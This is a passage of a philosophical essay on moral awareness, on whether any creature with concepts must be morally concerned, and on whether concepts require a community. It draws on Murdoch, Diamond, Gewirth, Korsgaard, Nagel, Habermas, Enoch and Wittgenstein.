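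A man in the corner seat saw the woman get on and is now pretending to be asleep because he knows he ought to offer her his seat. He is morally aware of her discomfort, since he has noticed it as something that matters morally, but he stays where he is.

Joan, by contrast, may get up without thinking about morality. *The Phenomenal Appreciation of Reasons* describes something similar in Huckleberry Finn, who helps Jim escape from slavery although he believes that helping him is wrong. On this account, Huck appreciates his moral reasons by feeling them pull him towards helping, much as a young jazz pianist feels that one chord should follow another. So moral awareness can be a judgement, as in the man with his eyes shut, or a felt pull, as in Huck, and a creature might have one without the other.

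### Where attention goes

Blum says that Joan perceives a morally relevant value that John misses. Vance and Werner (2022), in *Attentional Moral Perception*, consider two ways of understanding such claims. One is that Joan's experience represents moral properties, just as it represents the colour of the shopping bags. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Perception* explains why this view is attractive. If we could learn that an act is wrong by seeing its wrongness, as we learn that there is a cat in the room by seeing the cat, moral knowledge would not need a special method.

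Critics of moral perception object that wrongness has no distinctive look. They add that we perceive things by being causally affected by them, and that moral properties don't seem to cause anything. Audi (2015), in *Moral Perception Defended*, replies to such objections that we should not expect moral perception to work exactly like seeing ordinary objects in normal light.

Vance and Werner prefer a more modest view, on which Joan attends to features that make a moral difference, and this affects her moral judgements. These features are mostly non-moral. A wince is just a movement of the face, and a red traffic light has no moral importance until a driver goes through it and hits somebody. On this view, Joan needs to see only the tight grip and the shifting feet, which John barely notices. Vance and Werner think this view can explain why some people recognise a situation as a moral one before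 applying any theory to it, and why they are less often mistaken about who is suffering.

The pickpocket attends to the same grip and the same feet as Joan, and he may be mistaken even less often than she is. Vance and Werner can still deny that he perceives morally, because they require attention to influence moral thinking, and his attention influences only his choice of victim. On the view that Joan's experience represents a moral property, the pickpocket sees the discomfort but misses the property. Both views allow that someone can perceive another person's discomfort without being morally aware of it.

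### The gravy boat

On Kovesi's theory, people who know the same facts can differ in this way because a concept's purpose determines which facts are relevant to it. In their afterword to Kovesi's book, Ewin and Tapper give the example of a judge who owns shares in an insurance company. The shares are relevant when she declares her interests on taking office, but not when she decides whether a flying boat is a ship or a plane for insurance purposes.

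In Ewin and Tapper's version of Kovesi's inadvertence example, a dinner guest knocks over a gravy boat as she reaches for the salt. Suppose another guest comes from the community of bridge-builders who never blame or excuse one another. He sees her sleeve catch the handle, and he knows that she wanted the salt and didn't want to spill anything. But he doesn't think in terms of responsibility, so Ewin and Tapper would expect him to have trouble telling her inadvertence from carelessness.

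Prediction alone would not always let the bridge-builder tell careless spills from other spills. Careless people spill things more often, so he could sort spills by whether the same person is likely to spill something again, and at most dinners this would work quite well. But suppose a guest has just heard that her brother is dead, and she keeps knocking things over for the next week. The bridge-builder's method would group her with the careless. Anyone who thinks in terms of responsibility will say that she could hardly be expected to be careful. The bridge-builder could learn much more about what physically causes spills, and even about grief, without finding out why she belongs in a different group.

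He therefore lacks a concept that John on the train has. If someone nudged John and nodded towards the woman, he would probably be embarrassed and get up. A nudge would not help the bridge-builder, even though he knows what the guest wanted and how she feels.

Hare drew a sharper line between knowing the facts and judging them morally. According to *Thick Description Revisited* (Bergqvist, 2016), he held that adopting a set of concepts can always be distinguished in principle from adopting a moral view. Kovesi need not go so far, because people who have the concept of inadvertence already sort spills in a way that bears on blame. But he does think people can describe the same events for other purposes. Iris Murdoch, the British philosopher and novelist, doubted that we can do this when describing one another.

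### Murdoch's mother-in-law

Murdoch's best-known example comes from "The Idea of Perfection", an early 1960s essay. A mother-in-law, M, feels that her son has married beneath him. She finds his wife, D, vulgar, undignified and tiresomely juvenile, but never lets it show. Murdoch adds that D may since have moved away or died, so M has no further chance to treat her well or badly. M then admits to herself that she is snobbish and jealous. She tries to look again at the D she remembers, and gradually comes to see her as simple, spontaneous and youthful.

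The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Iris Murdoch* explains that Murdoch uses the example against philosophers who thought morality was mainly about choosing what to do. M does nothing anyone could observe and makes no decision about how to behave, but she has still been morally active.

The example also counts against a neat division between awareness and moral awareness. M has not discovered new facts that a camera would record. Nor has she kept her old description of D and come to approve of what it describes, since "juvenile" and "youthful" are rival descriptions. When M saw D as juvenile, she was already seeing her unfairly. For Murdoch, M was never aware of D without also having a moral view of her.

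Murdoch thinks this is how we are aware of people generally. What we find funny, how we speak or keep silent, and how we size up other people all belong to what she calls the fabric of a person's being. Morality goes on continually and is not "switched off" between explicit choices. In her view, fantasy is the main obstacle to seeing other people, more than the pursuit of our own interests. We see them through stories that suit us, and it takes moral effort to see that they are separate from us and just as real.

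Murdoch also wrote that moral concepts set up a different world for different purposes, rather than moving about within the one that science and logic have already set up. Kovesi could have agreed that moral concepts serve different purposes. But he thought we can describe a man for a tailor or a tax office without taking a moral point of view, whereas Murdoch thought any way of regarding another person is already just or unjust to him to some degree.

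Bergqvist (2018), in *Moral Perception, Thick Concepts and Perspectivalism*, connects this with how people act. She borrows an example from Millgram in which someone thinks a man is aloof and is cold to him in return, but would naturally be more open if she saw that he was shy. Bergqvist takes Murdoch to hold that we are morally responsible for getting such descriptions right, unlike descriptions of anemones in a vase.

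A follower of Murdoch would therefore deny that the pickpocket noticed what Joan noticed, since she saw a tired woman and he saw an easy target. This is plausible for a pickpocket who has simply learned that people with bags don't look down. But a more skilled pickpocket knows that the woman is tired, expects her to head for the first free seat, and positions himself accordingly. He can see her as an easy target only because he also sees that she is uncomfortable.

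### Diamond on living with a concept

The American philosopher Cora Diamond developed Murdoch's view in "'We Are Perpetually Moralists'" (1996). Lovibond (2020), in *The Elusiveness of the Ethical*, describes Diamond's target as a "departmental" conception of morality, on which moral thought is one branch of thought among others, like thought about the weather or botany. Diamond has compared ethics with logic. Logic has no subject matter of its own, because thoughts about anything can be logical or illogical, and she suggests that an ethical spirit can likewise enter into thought about anything. Cordner and Gleeson (2016), in *Cora Diamond and the Moral Imagination*, suggest that her work gives a plausible meaning to Wittgenstein's remark that ethics is transcendental.

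In "Losing Your Concepts" (1988), Diamond applies this approach to concepts themselves. She thinks that grasping a descriptive concept includes being able to take part in a life with it, whereas philosophers often assume that it is only a matter of knowing which things to group under the concept. She contrasts the concept of a human being with that of a member of the species *Homo sapiens*. The two concepts cover the same creatures but have very different places in our lives. We give human beings names, hold funerals for them, and wonder what became of them after school. A zoologist can count members of *Homo sapiens* without doing any of this.

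If Diamond is right, some concepts require more than the ability to sort things correctly. A creature that could identify human beings with perfect accuracy and predict their movements might have only the zoologist's concept of a human being and lack the ordinary one. This would be more surprising than lacking the concept of murder, because the ordinary concept of a human being does not look especially moral.

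Diamond convincingly distinguishes the concept of a human being from that of a member of *Homo sapiens*. By Peacocke's test, the two are distinct if someone could find it informative that members of *Homo sapiens* are human beings, and Diamond's creature might. But it is harder to show that living with the concept of a human being requires moral concern. People also spread rumours about one another, hold grudges for decades, and stay away from funerals out of spite. Someone who did only these things would still be taking part in human life, and would need the concept of a human being to do so.

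### Whether "moral" still excludes anything

Lovibond welcomes Diamond's defence of ordinary moral intelligence but sees difficulties in the idea that morality is all-pervasive. One obvious difficulty is that "moral" may no longer distinguish anything from anything else. Mary Midgley, in *Is Moral a Dirty Word*, proposes that the word's central function is to mark a certain seriousness and importance, as when someone says that we can't just do what we fancy because there is a moral question involved. If noticing a stranger's scarf always involves a moral question too, there is no point in saying that anything in particular does.

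Murdoch anticipates this objection in *Metaphysics as a Guide to Morals* (1992). She imagines someone asking whether she is saying that every single second has a moral tag, and answers, "Yes, roughly."

The best defence of this answer is that "moral" can name a scale as well as a point on it. Read this way, Murdoch's view is not empty. All our awareness of other people might fall somewhere on a moral scale, just as every object has a temperature even if it isn't hot. Words such as "fair", "petty" and "callous" would mark different places on that scale, and Midgley's speaker could use "a moral question" for the cases where a great deal is at stake.

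However, it does not show that everyone who is aware of other people is morally aware of them. If my awareness of other people falls on a moral scale, somebody could judge me by it, but I need not have noticed anything as mattering morally, just as a thing can have a temperature without being able to feel heat. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of being amused when someone makes fun of a disabled person. The amusement reflects badly on the person who feels it, and on Murdoch's view it is part of their moral being. But it is hardly a sign of moral awareness, and someone more aware of what was wrong with the joke might not have laughed.

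The scale also may not apply to every creature that is conscious of others. A cat may watch a mouse for an hour with complete concentration, and nobody thinks the cat is being unfair to the mouse. We judge M by how she sees D because M can look again and do better. When we place someone's awareness on the scale, we already assume that she is capable of moral awareness, so we cannot use the scale to prove that any creature conscious of others must be capable of it too.

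### The torturer

Some people study pain closely in order to cause it. A torturer watches his prisoner's face for signs that he is about to faint, and remembers which threat made him go pale. Bergqvist mentions the comparison between a person of good character, who may see more in a situation than others do, and a radiologist, who sees more in an X-ray than a layman. But the torturer has also trained himself to notice what others would miss. If close attention to another person is always moral activity, the torturer's attention seems to count as moral activity too.

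Murdoch can reply by distinguishing attention from looking. Silvia Panizza points out in *Moral Perception Beyond Supervenience* that philosophers sometimes use words such as "seeing" and "attention" to imply success and sometimes use them neutrally. In "The Idea of Perfection", Murdoch says that on the whole she would like to keep "attention" as a good word and use a more general word, such as "looking", neutrally. On this usage, the torturer looks hard at his prisoner but does not attend to him. This answers the counterexample, but it also means accepting that a person can be closely aware of someone else's pain without engaging in the moral activity Murdoch calls attention.

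She could add that the torturer fails to see that the prisoner is as real as he is. This may be true of an interrogator who thinks of prisoners only as sources of information. It is less plausible for a sadist, who would get no pleasure from hurting a dummy. He wants his victim to be a person with a past and loved ones, because that gives him more to destroy.

Kieran Setiya, who defends a view like Murdoch's, has a more general explanation of how people can apply a moral concept competently and remain unmoved. He points out that Murdoch recognised two senses of knowing what a word means. One is the ordinary competence that speakers of a language share. The other is a deeper understanding that can keep growing, so that someone may have a different idea of courage at forty from the one she had at twenty. Setiya holds that a person who fully understood the facts would be moved by them. If we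 extend this to pain, the torturer has the ordinary competence but not the deeper understanding.

If having the concept of pain took perfect understanding, the torturer would lack it, but so would everyone else, since Murdoch thought that we can only aim at a perfect understanding of another person and never reach it. A defender of Murdoch could choose a lower standard that still just excludes the torturer, but she would need some reason for choosing it other than that he is a torturer. She cannot say that he fails to recognise pain in unfamiliar cases, which was McDowell's reason for thinking that an outsider could not master a moral concept. The torturer's work depends on recognising pain in people he has never met, including those who are trying to hide it.

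Diamond can accommodate the torturer more easily. Suppose he makes a prisoner undress in front of the prisoner's son. To think of this, he has to know what nakedness and being a father mean to people, so he clearly has some share in life with the concept of a human being. He may also know that what he is doing is degrading. If so, he is morally aware of it and does it for that reason. Such a torturer is therefore a poor example of someone without moral awareness. The pickpocket is a better example, since he needs to know only that the woman is tired and where she will want to sit.

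### What a creature without moral awareness would lack

A creature could be aware of other people's pain, fear and tiredness, and have concepts of all three, without being morally aware of any of them. Doctors use the concept of pain in diagnosis, and someone who only wants a quiet night has reason to know whether his neighbour's toothache is likely to get worse. Murdoch's and Diamond's arguments don't show that all of these people must notice the pain as something that matters morally.

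But if the creature had never noticed that anything mattered morally, and could not be brought to notice it, it would lack some concepts as well as a feeling. Like the bridge-builder at dinner, it would have no concept of inadvertence. By Ewin and Tapper's account, it could not have the concept of murder either, and if Diamond is right, it might also lack the concept of a human being.

A creature with all these concepts could certainly lack moral awareness on a particular occasion, as John does even though he has every concept that Joan has. It is more doubtful that it could lack moral awareness altogether. The creature would have to be able to say, if asked, that the woman's discomfort mattered morally. If it meant what it said, it would at that moment be morally aware of her discomfort, however little it cared. It might mean only that people on trains would say the discomfort mattered,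 as the anthropologist reports what the villagers call unchaste. But the anthropologist uses only one moral concept from the outside and has others of her own, while this creature would have to use all of them from the outside.

It could more easily lack the pull that makes Joan stand up. The man in the corner judges that he ought to stand but stays in his seat, so a person can evidently make the judgement when the pull is weak. His case does not show that someone who had never felt the pull could make the same judgement, because he probably felt a little of it, or he would not have bothered to shut his eyes.

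## Arguments that any rational agent is committed to morality

Unlike the man in the corner seat, the pickpocket by the door does not believe that he ought to stand up. Ewin's argument from co-operation has little force against him, since he can live off other people's sense of justice without having one. Other philosophers have tried to persuade people like him by starting from a single person who acts for reasons and arguing that this person has already accepted something that leads to morality.

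If they are right, and if having concepts makes a creature an agent of this kind, then every creature with concepts is committed to morality. This would be true whether or not the creature lived with others, needed sleep or cared for its young, so it would apply to the intelligent sharks and to the being that could defeat the whole human race, which Ewin's argument left out. But the conclusion depends on two claims, that agents are committed to morality and that creatures with concepts are agents. The philosophers who take this approach have argued almost entirely for the first claim.

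### Gewirth's argument

The American philosopher Alan Gewirth gave an unusually detailed argument of this kind in *Reason and Morality* (1978). He defines an agent as anyone who can control his behaviour by unforced choice, knows the relevant circumstances, and pursues purposes he regards as good. "Good" means only that he thinks them worth pursuing. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Gewirth (1912-2004)* gives the example of a burglar, who thinks other people's possessions are worth the trouble of breaking in.

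Whatever an agent's purposes are, he needs freedom and well-being to achieve them. Freedom is the ability to control what he does by his own informed choice. Well-being starts with life, health and food, and also includes whatever keeps his abilities from shrinking, such as not having his money stolen.

Each agent goes through the argument on his own behalf. Pomona College's *Gewirth’s Argument* (2021), a handout for a course on ethics, sets it out in fourteen steps, which we can shorten to eight:

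1. I do X for some purpose E.
2. E is good.
3. My freedom and well-being are necessary goods, because I cannot achieve my purposes without them.
4. So I cannot accept being without them.
5. I therefore have a right to each of them, which means that everybody else ought at least to leave them alone.
6. I have these rights because I am an agent with purposes.
7. All agents with purposes have rights to freedom and well-being.
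8. I ought to respect these rights in the people my actions affect, as well as in myself.

Suppose the pickpocket takes the woman's purse to pay his rent. If the argument works, he is committed to thinking that she has a right not to be robbed, because losing her money leaves her less able to pursue her own purposes.

Gewirth argues that each agent must accept that he has rights or contradict himself. He doesn't try to deduce rights from the bare fact that people are agents. In *Can Utilitarianism Justify Any Moral Rights?*, he explains where the contradiction lies. If the pickpocket denies that he has a right to freedom, he has to deny that other people ought to leave him free. He then has to accept that they may lock him up, and so that it is permissible for him not to be free, which contradicts his earlier claim that he must be free.

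Gewirth uses a similar argument to extend the rights to everyone else. If the pickpocket says that he has his rights only because he is unusually clever, he must accept that he would have none if he were stupid. But a stupid agent also needs freedom and well-being, and by the earlier steps he must claim rights to them. So the pickpocket's claim cannot rest on his cleverness.

### From what I need to what you owe me

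Gewirth calls the rights the agent first claims for himself "prudential" because they rest only on his own interests. They become moral rights when he grants them to everybody. Most of the dispute is about whether an agent must make any claim for himself that commits him to granting everybody the same rights.

Martin Golding objects that a prudent amoralist, who looks after himself and ignores morality, has no use for the language of rights and neither claims rights nor denies having them. Gewirth replies that even this person must use the word "ought". If a tree is falling on him and he can save himself only by jumping clear, he will think that he ought to jump. He must then think that he ought to be free to jump, and therefore that other people ought not to hold him down. If they owe him that freedom, he has a right to it.

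The weak point is the move from what the agent ought to do to what other people ought to do. A chess player who wants to win ought to protect her queen, and she needs her opponent not to take it. But she doesn't think he ought to leave it alone, and she would think he was playing badly if he did.

White, in *If You Can Understand This Essay, Then You Have Moral Rights*, complains that Gewirth's critics, including Alasdair MacIntyre and Bernard Williams, overlook the difference between goods that people happen to want, such as winning at chess, and goods that no agent can do without, such as breathing. He argues that you must agree it would be all right to resist someone who was trying to stop you breathing, and that you must therefore deny that the attacker has a right to stop you.

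But White also describes a case that counts against this inference. Suppose you will freeze to death without White's coat and believe that your best chance of getting it is to kill him. White says that until the argument reaches morality, you would be obliged to try. Presumably White would have just as good a reason to fight back, since he needs his life too. So two people can each have a prudential right to do what the other has a prudential right to prevent. You can resist an attacker, and think you are right to, without denying that he has a similar right to attack. The fight is more desperate because the good is necessary, but that necessity gives neither of you a reason to give way.

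The difficulty comes from the word "right". Pomona College's notes for the same course explain a prudential right as a statement of what a person needs others to do to achieve his aims. If that is all it means, the pickpocket can agree that the woman has prudential rights too. She needs him not to rob her, but this gives him no reason to stop. If a right instead gives others a reason to hold back, he cannot claim one merely because he is an agent without granting it to her. But he need not claim such a right, since he can run from the police without thinking that they ought to let him go.

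Philosophers still defend Gewirth. *Gewirthian Prudence, Generic Agency, and Moral Rights* (2024) argues that a prudent agent has to identify with the role of a generic agent, meaning someone with the needs that all agents have. A pickpocket can see that he fits this description, but it is less clear why he should reason as an agent in general rather than as the particular agent who wants to steal a purse.

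### Nagel on being one person among others

Thomas Nagel had already tried to answer a question like this in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970). If there is a reason for anyone to promote her own happiness, then I have a reason to promote mine and you have a reason to promote yours, but neither of us has a reason to promote the other's. Nagel called such reasons subjective, and philosophers now usually call them agent-relative. If instead there is a reason for anyone to promote any person's happiness, then each of us has a reason to promote both your happiness and mine, and the reason is objective, or agent-neutral. Nagel argued that we must regard all our reasons as objective.

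Korsgaard (1993), in *The Reasons We Can Share*, explains the central idea with an example. I am tormenting a stranger, and somebody asks how I would like it if a stranger did that to me. I would resent it as well as dislike it. To resent it is to think that my tormentor has a reason to stop, because I dislike what he is doing. But to him I am just some person or other, so I must think that anyone's dislike of being tormented gives the tormentor a reason to stop. I must therefore think that I have a reason to stop tormenting the stranger.

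Nagel thinks that if I accept all this about myself but deny it about the stranger, I am failing to see myself as one person among others who are equally real. He regards this as a practical form of solipsism, the belief that nobody else has a mind.

The argument works well against a pickpocket who is outraged when somebody steals his own wallet. But another pickpocket might dislike the loss, and keep his wallet in an inside pocket from then on, without thinking that the thief had any reason to leave it alone. Few people are this consistent, but the argument has to cover every agent, and a creature incapable of resentment would never make the judgement that the argument starts from.

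The charge of solipsism is also hard to prove. A sadist who would get no pleasure from hurting a dummy doesn't doubt that his victim is as real as he is. He lacks any wish to help, and Nagel needs to show that this is a failure to grasp the victim's reality and not just a failure to care about it.

Thomas (2026), in *The Solipsism of Self-Interest*, reports that Nicholas Sturgeon refuted the details of Nagel's argument in 1974 and that Nagel gave it up. Thomas tries to revive its main idea. He imagines an observer who knows every fact about two people, A and B, including how it feels to be each of them. If the observer controlled both, he would have no reason to favour A. Thomas argues that if the observer then became A, he would learn nothing new, because he already knew how it feels to be A, and so he would gain no new reason to put A first. An egoist can agree that there is no new fact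 here and still hold that the same facts give different people different reasons, just as the same football result gives one team's supporters a reason to celebrate and the other's a reason to be disappointed.

Nagel came to accept that some reasons belong to one person only. As Korsgaard describes his later view, someone who longs to climb Kilimanjaro may have a good reason to climb it, although nobody else has a reason to help him. But Nagel did not think this about pain. In *The limits of objectivity*, he imagines a man in hospital with severe burns who understands why his groaning neighbour has a reason to take a painkiller. The man still asks why the neighbour's pain should give him any reason to want the neighbour to have the painkiller, a question Nagel calls crazy.

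A question can be crazy without involving a contradiction, and philosophers have found serious faults in the arguments meant to show that there is one. Rachels (2002) examined several arguments from Nagel's work for the view that my reason to end my pain is a reason for everybody, and concluded that all but one fail utterly. Powell, in *Revisiting Nagel on Altruism*, holds that any argument of the kind Nagel gave in 1970 must fail.

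### Korsgaard on public reasons

Christine Korsgaard, an American Kantian philosopher, starts from the fact that human beings can step back from their impulses and ask whether to act on them. To answer, a person needs some conception of who they are, perhaps as a mother, a doctor or a citizen, that makes some actions worth doing and rules out others. They can give up any of these roles, but not the need for some such conception, because that need comes from being a reflective animal. Korsgaard concludes that anyone who treats anything as a reason must value their own humanity, since without it they would have no reasons.

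So far this concerns only how each person must regard herself. Gewirth relies on consistency to extend the conclusion to other people. Korsgaard admits that consistency isn't enough, because I can accept that your wants give you reasons without accepting that they give me any.

Korsgaard thinks the gap appears only because philosophers imagine that reasons are private, and she argues against this using Wittgenstein's argument that there could be no private language. To say that a word means something is to say how one ought to take it, which requires someone to lay down the rule and someone who can obey or break it. Korsgaard argues that reasons also require two parties. If I call out your name as you walk past, you can keep walking, but you will be ignoring me. You will probably feel that you owe me a reason in return, such as being late for an appointment. According to Korsgaard, I have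 given you a reason to stop just by speaking to you in a language you know.

One can understand a reason without being bound by it. At an auction, I may know that you want a painting because your grandmother painted it. I can explain your reason to my friends and use it to predict how high you will bid. Your reason is then not private in any sense Wittgenstein objected to, but I may still think I have no reason to let you have the painting.

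Korsgaard argues that reasons require two parties, but she allows that both can be parts of a single person, the self that thinks and the self that acts. This also makes it harder for her to show that rational agents have obligations to other people. A solitary thinker already has both parts, so it follows only that others could in principle understand the thinker's reasons.

Korsgaard has a better case when she describes what people do together. In her example, a student asks for a meeting, the teacher has to finish a letter and go home, and they settle on three o'clock the next day. She says they have made one decision together, and that it would be a strange misdescription to say each consulted private reasons and announced a result until the results happened to match. This is plausible for teachers and students. But a car dealer and a customer can understand each other's reasons very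 well and agree on a price while each is trying to get the better of the other. Language makes it possible for people to share reasons, but it doesn't seem to require them to.

In her 1993 article, Korsgaard holds that people's interests become shared values because of the attitude people take towards one another. The indifferent creature may lack this attitude, even though it can easily follow a conversation.

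### Habermas on what arguing presupposes

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas held that anyone who argues is committed to morality. He took from Karl-Otto Apel the idea of a performative contradiction, in which someone's act of asserting something presupposes the opposite of what he asserts, as when a man says aloud that he is not speaking.

Habermas thinks that people who argue against morality are in a similar position. Anyone who seriously tries to convince others presupposes that everyone able to speak may join in, question any claim and express their own needs, and that the better argument should settle the matter without threats. According to Epoché Magazine (2023), Habermas finds a universal principle in these presuppositions and bases the rest of morality on it. Roughly, a norm is valid only if everyone it affects could freely accept the consequences of everyone's following it.

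This is awkward for someone who gives a public lecture to prove that most of his audience don't deserve a hearing, but the pickpocket isn't trying to convince anyone. Habermas answers the sceptic who refuses to argue by saying that nobody can stay out of everyday communication for long without destroying himself, which is close to what Ewin said about giving up co-operation. But the pickpocket doesn't need to stay out of it, because he can argue honestly with his friends about football all evening and still rob someone on the way home.

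The norms that Habermas describes govern who may speak and how a claim may win acceptance. A philosopher could follow all of them during a seminar and then steal a colleague's umbrella. To condemn the theft, Habermas needs the further premise that people should treat one another, even outside arguments, in ways they could all accept in an argument. It is doubtful that the philosopher accepted this premise merely by taking part in the seminar.

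### Enoch's shmagent

Gewirth and Korsgaard both look for the source of morality in what it is to be an agent. Philosophers call this general strategy constitutivism and often explain it by comparison with games. Somebody who moves a rook diagonally is not playing chess at all, because the rule about rooks is part of what makes the game chess. Similarly, constitutivists hope to find norms that nobody could reject and still count as acting.

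Enoch (2006), in *Agency, shmagency*, imagines someone who doesn't mind failing to count as an agent. When Korsgaard tells him that he cannot be an agent without trying to make himself into a unified self, he replies that she can classify him as she pleases. If agents have to try to unify themselves, he is happy to be a "shmagent", who lacks whatever is essential to agency but otherwise resembles an agent as closely as possible. Enoch infers that constitutivists have to show that we have a reason to be agents, and that any such reason cannot come from the nature of agency.

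Constitutivists often reply that agency, unlike chess, is inescapable. The shmagent asks for a reason to be an agent, and asking for reasons is something agents do. Enoch's *Shmagency Revisited* (2010) compares the shmagent to a sceptic about knowledge. The sceptic can use our standards of evidence against us without accepting them, because the problem he raises is one for those who do accept them. The shmagent might use our demand for reasons in the same way.

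Paakkunainen (2018) gives a simpler answer in *Doing Away with the “Shmagency” Objection to Constitutivism*. The nature of agency could give agents reasons to act even if nobody had a reason to be an agent. This seems right, since I have a reason to drink when I'm thirsty even if I have no reason to be an animal that gets thirsty. But constitutivists still have to show that the norms built into agency are reasons and not just standards for classifying agents. Ferrero points out in *Constitutivism, Moral* that we may have good reason to destroy a knife even if it is a perfect example of its kind.

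Enoch's question of why one should be an agent matters less here than it does in ethics. We want to know what a creature with concepts has already accepted, and if it is an agent, asking why it should be one doesn't undo that. The shmagent is a bigger problem because he understands what Korsgaard tells him and makes a clever reply, so he evidently has concepts. If he really isn't an agent, then creatures can have concepts without being agents. A constitutivist can insist that anyone who talks like this is an agent, whatever he calls himself. But then being an agent takes very little, which makes it harder to believe that morality follows from it.

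Some philosophers who share Kant's respect for persons don't think that being rational commits an agent to morality. J. David Velleman believes that morality is mostly about valuing people as persons, but he writes in *Sociality and Solitude* that this valuing is rooted in human nature, not in the requirements of pure practical reason. If so, a rational creature with a different nature might not value persons at all.

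### Being committed to a norm and caring about it

Even if one of these arguments works, it shows only what agents are committed to. People are committed to whatever follows from what they accept, whether or not they have noticed it. A gambler who believes that each spin of a roulette wheel is independent of the others is committed to thinking that red is never due. But he may never have drawn that conclusion, or he may have drawn it and still feel, after eight blacks in a row, that red must be coming.

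If Gewirth is right, the pickpocket is committed to the woman's rights as soon as he reaches into her coat, but he may never have thought about them. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Gewirth's conclusion is strictly that rational agents must hold that all agents have these rights, and that they therefore have as good a reason as there could be to respect them. The pickpocket could follow the argument, find no mistake in it, and keep stealing because he doesn't care about the reason it gives him.

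Habermas (1998) acknowledges that when morality no longer depends on God and the hope of salvation, moral knowledge becomes detached from moral motivation.

Moral concern therefore requires more than this kind of commitment, since somebody can be committed to treating moral considerations as reasons without ever doing so. A defender of these arguments can answer that a fully rational agent acts on the conclusions he accepts, so he would have both the commitment and the concern. That may be so, but having concepts doesn't require full rationality. Nobody is perfectly rational, and people still have concepts, as the gambler has the concept of chance.

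A successful argument would show that the creature's indifference conflicts with something it accepts itself, so we could no longer say that it simply cares about different things from us. But the argument could not show that the creature lacks the concept of murder, because a creature must have a concept before it can contradict itself about the things that fall under it.

### Whether creatures with concepts are agents

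These arguments apply to all creatures with concepts only if every such creature is an agent of the right kind. White admits that his version of Gewirth's argument covers only agents who can use language well enough to follow it. A typical three-year-old has concepts. She can tell dogs from cats, and if she calls a fox a dog, her father can correct her and she will get it right next time. She also has purposes and acts on them, but she cannot understand the argument, so it gives her no reason to claim rights for herself. White thinks we should grant her some rights anyway, for other reasons.

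Gewirth might answer that the child makes the required judgements implicitly. When she screams because her brother has taken her juice, she does seem to regard the juice as worth having. But Gewirth's contradiction arises only for someone who thinks that other people may interfere with her, and a child with no notion of what people may and may not do cannot think that. The argument therefore applies only to agents who already have some concept of permission, and it cannot show that a creature with only the concepts of juice and dogs is committed to anything moral.

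Korsgaard's argument also leaves out many creatures. She says a hungry animal has a reason to eat and in a sense perceives it, but does not know that it has a reason. Only a creature that can step back from its hunger and ask whether to act on it needs a conception of who it is. Ewin and Tapper saw no obvious reason to deny that dogs have concepts. Suppose a dog barks at a man in a strange hat, then catches his scent and wags its tail. It seems to have mistaken its owner for a stranger and then corrected itself. It responded to the evidence without asking whether the evidence was a good reason to change its mind.

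A philosopher could set a higher standard, on which a creature has a concept only if it can ask whether it is applying the concept correctly. That would exclude the dog and perhaps the three-year-old. But this standard requires reflection on reasons for belief, and all the arguments except Habermas's are about reasons for action. A conscious being rooted in a riverbed like a plant could watch the fish go by, wonder which are eels, and change its mind when one turns out to have scales. It would be reflecting on its reasons for belief, but since it couldn't move, it would have hardly any occasion to reflect on what to do.

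Gewirth's defenders could point out that the being still chooses which fish to watch. White counts reading an article as acting for a purpose, so watching a fish should count too, and the being needs its life and eyesight to do it. That would make it an agent of a sort. But if it had never met or imagined another agent, it would have nobody to claim rights against or grant them to.

Concepts about human life are much harder to separate from agency. Someone who has the concept of a promise has to understand that people act for reasons, and that having promised to do something is supposed to be one of them. He can hardly understand this without being able to think about reasons for acting, including his own. So if Gewirth's or Korsgaard's argument were sound, anyone who knew what a promise was would be committed to morality, even if he felt no guilt about breaking his promises.

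## Whether concepts need a community

The being rooted in the riverbed, which wonders whether the passing fish are eels, has never met another creature. Some philosophers would say that it therefore can't wonder about anything, because nothing in its life could give it the idea of being wrong. If they are right, having any concept at all may require morality. Even the concept of an eel would require company, and living in company might require a sense of justice, as Ewin argued about people who reason together.

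Every argument of this kind depends on the claim that concepts need a community. If a creature that had always been alone could have the concept of an eel, then having concepts wouldn't require moral concern, even if Ewin were right about everything people need in order to live together. Kovesi's remark that people form concepts from the point of view of anyone doesn't establish the claim, since he was explaining how words come to be shared. The hermit doesn't disprove it either, because he learned his concepts from other people before he left them.

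### A diary that nobody else could read

Wittgenstein used "private language" to mean a language that only its speaker could understand, because its words refer to sensations that only the speaker can know. A diary in code isn't private in this sense, because someone else might crack the code. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Private Language* explains, Wittgenstein's main example is a diarist who writes "S" whenever he has a certain sensation. The diarist can't define "S" in ordinary words, and the sensation has no outward signs. He can only concentrate on the sensation, write "S", and hope that he has given the letter a meaning.

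The next day the diarist writes "S" again. If he means "the sort of sensation I am having now", he cannot be wrong, so he isn't really reporting anything. If he means "the sensation I called S yesterday", then something he did yesterday must have settled which later sensations would count as the same, but he has only his present impression that it did. Wittgenstein compares using that impression as a check to buying several copies of the morning paper to make sure its reports are true.

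A person can misremember a definition only if there was one to remember, and the diarist has given us no reason to think there was. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore rejects the reading of the diarist example as a worry about bad memory. Many readers have taken it that way and objected that people misremember public things too.

In Wittgenstein's next version of the example, the diarist finds that a gauge shows his blood pressure rising whenever he has the sensation. "S" now has a use in predicting these rises, and his predictions can be wrong. But other people could also learn to use "S", so it is no longer private. The diarist needed a check that didn't depend on his own impressions, and the gauge was enough.

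### A castaway from birth

Philosophers often discuss a Robinson Crusoe who, unlike Defoe's, has been alone since birth. Suppose he scratches a cross on the rocks above any cove that the tide cuts off. One evening the tide comes in while he is in a cove he has marked, and he finds that he can walk out along a ledge that stays dry even at high water. He then rubs out the cross. He seems to have made a mistake and corrected it without any help.

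The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that the private language argument doesn't rule out such a person, because he lives in a world independent of his impressions. But someone could still ask why we should say that he corrected a mistake rather than changed what the cross meant.

Saul Kripke raised a general form of this question in 1982, using addition as his example. Suppose a schoolgirl has done hundreds of sums correctly, but none with a number over a thousand. Her answers fit the rule of addition, but they also fit a strange rule that agrees with addition up to a thousand and gives 5 after that, so they don't settle which rule she was following. If she recites a formula to herself, we can still ask what makes it true that she understands it in the usual way. Kripke took Wittgenstein to conclude that no fact about the girl settles which rule she means. We can say that she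 means addition because other people have tested her and accept her as someone who can add. On this view, Crusoe's crosses are neither right nor wrong, since he has nobody to test him.

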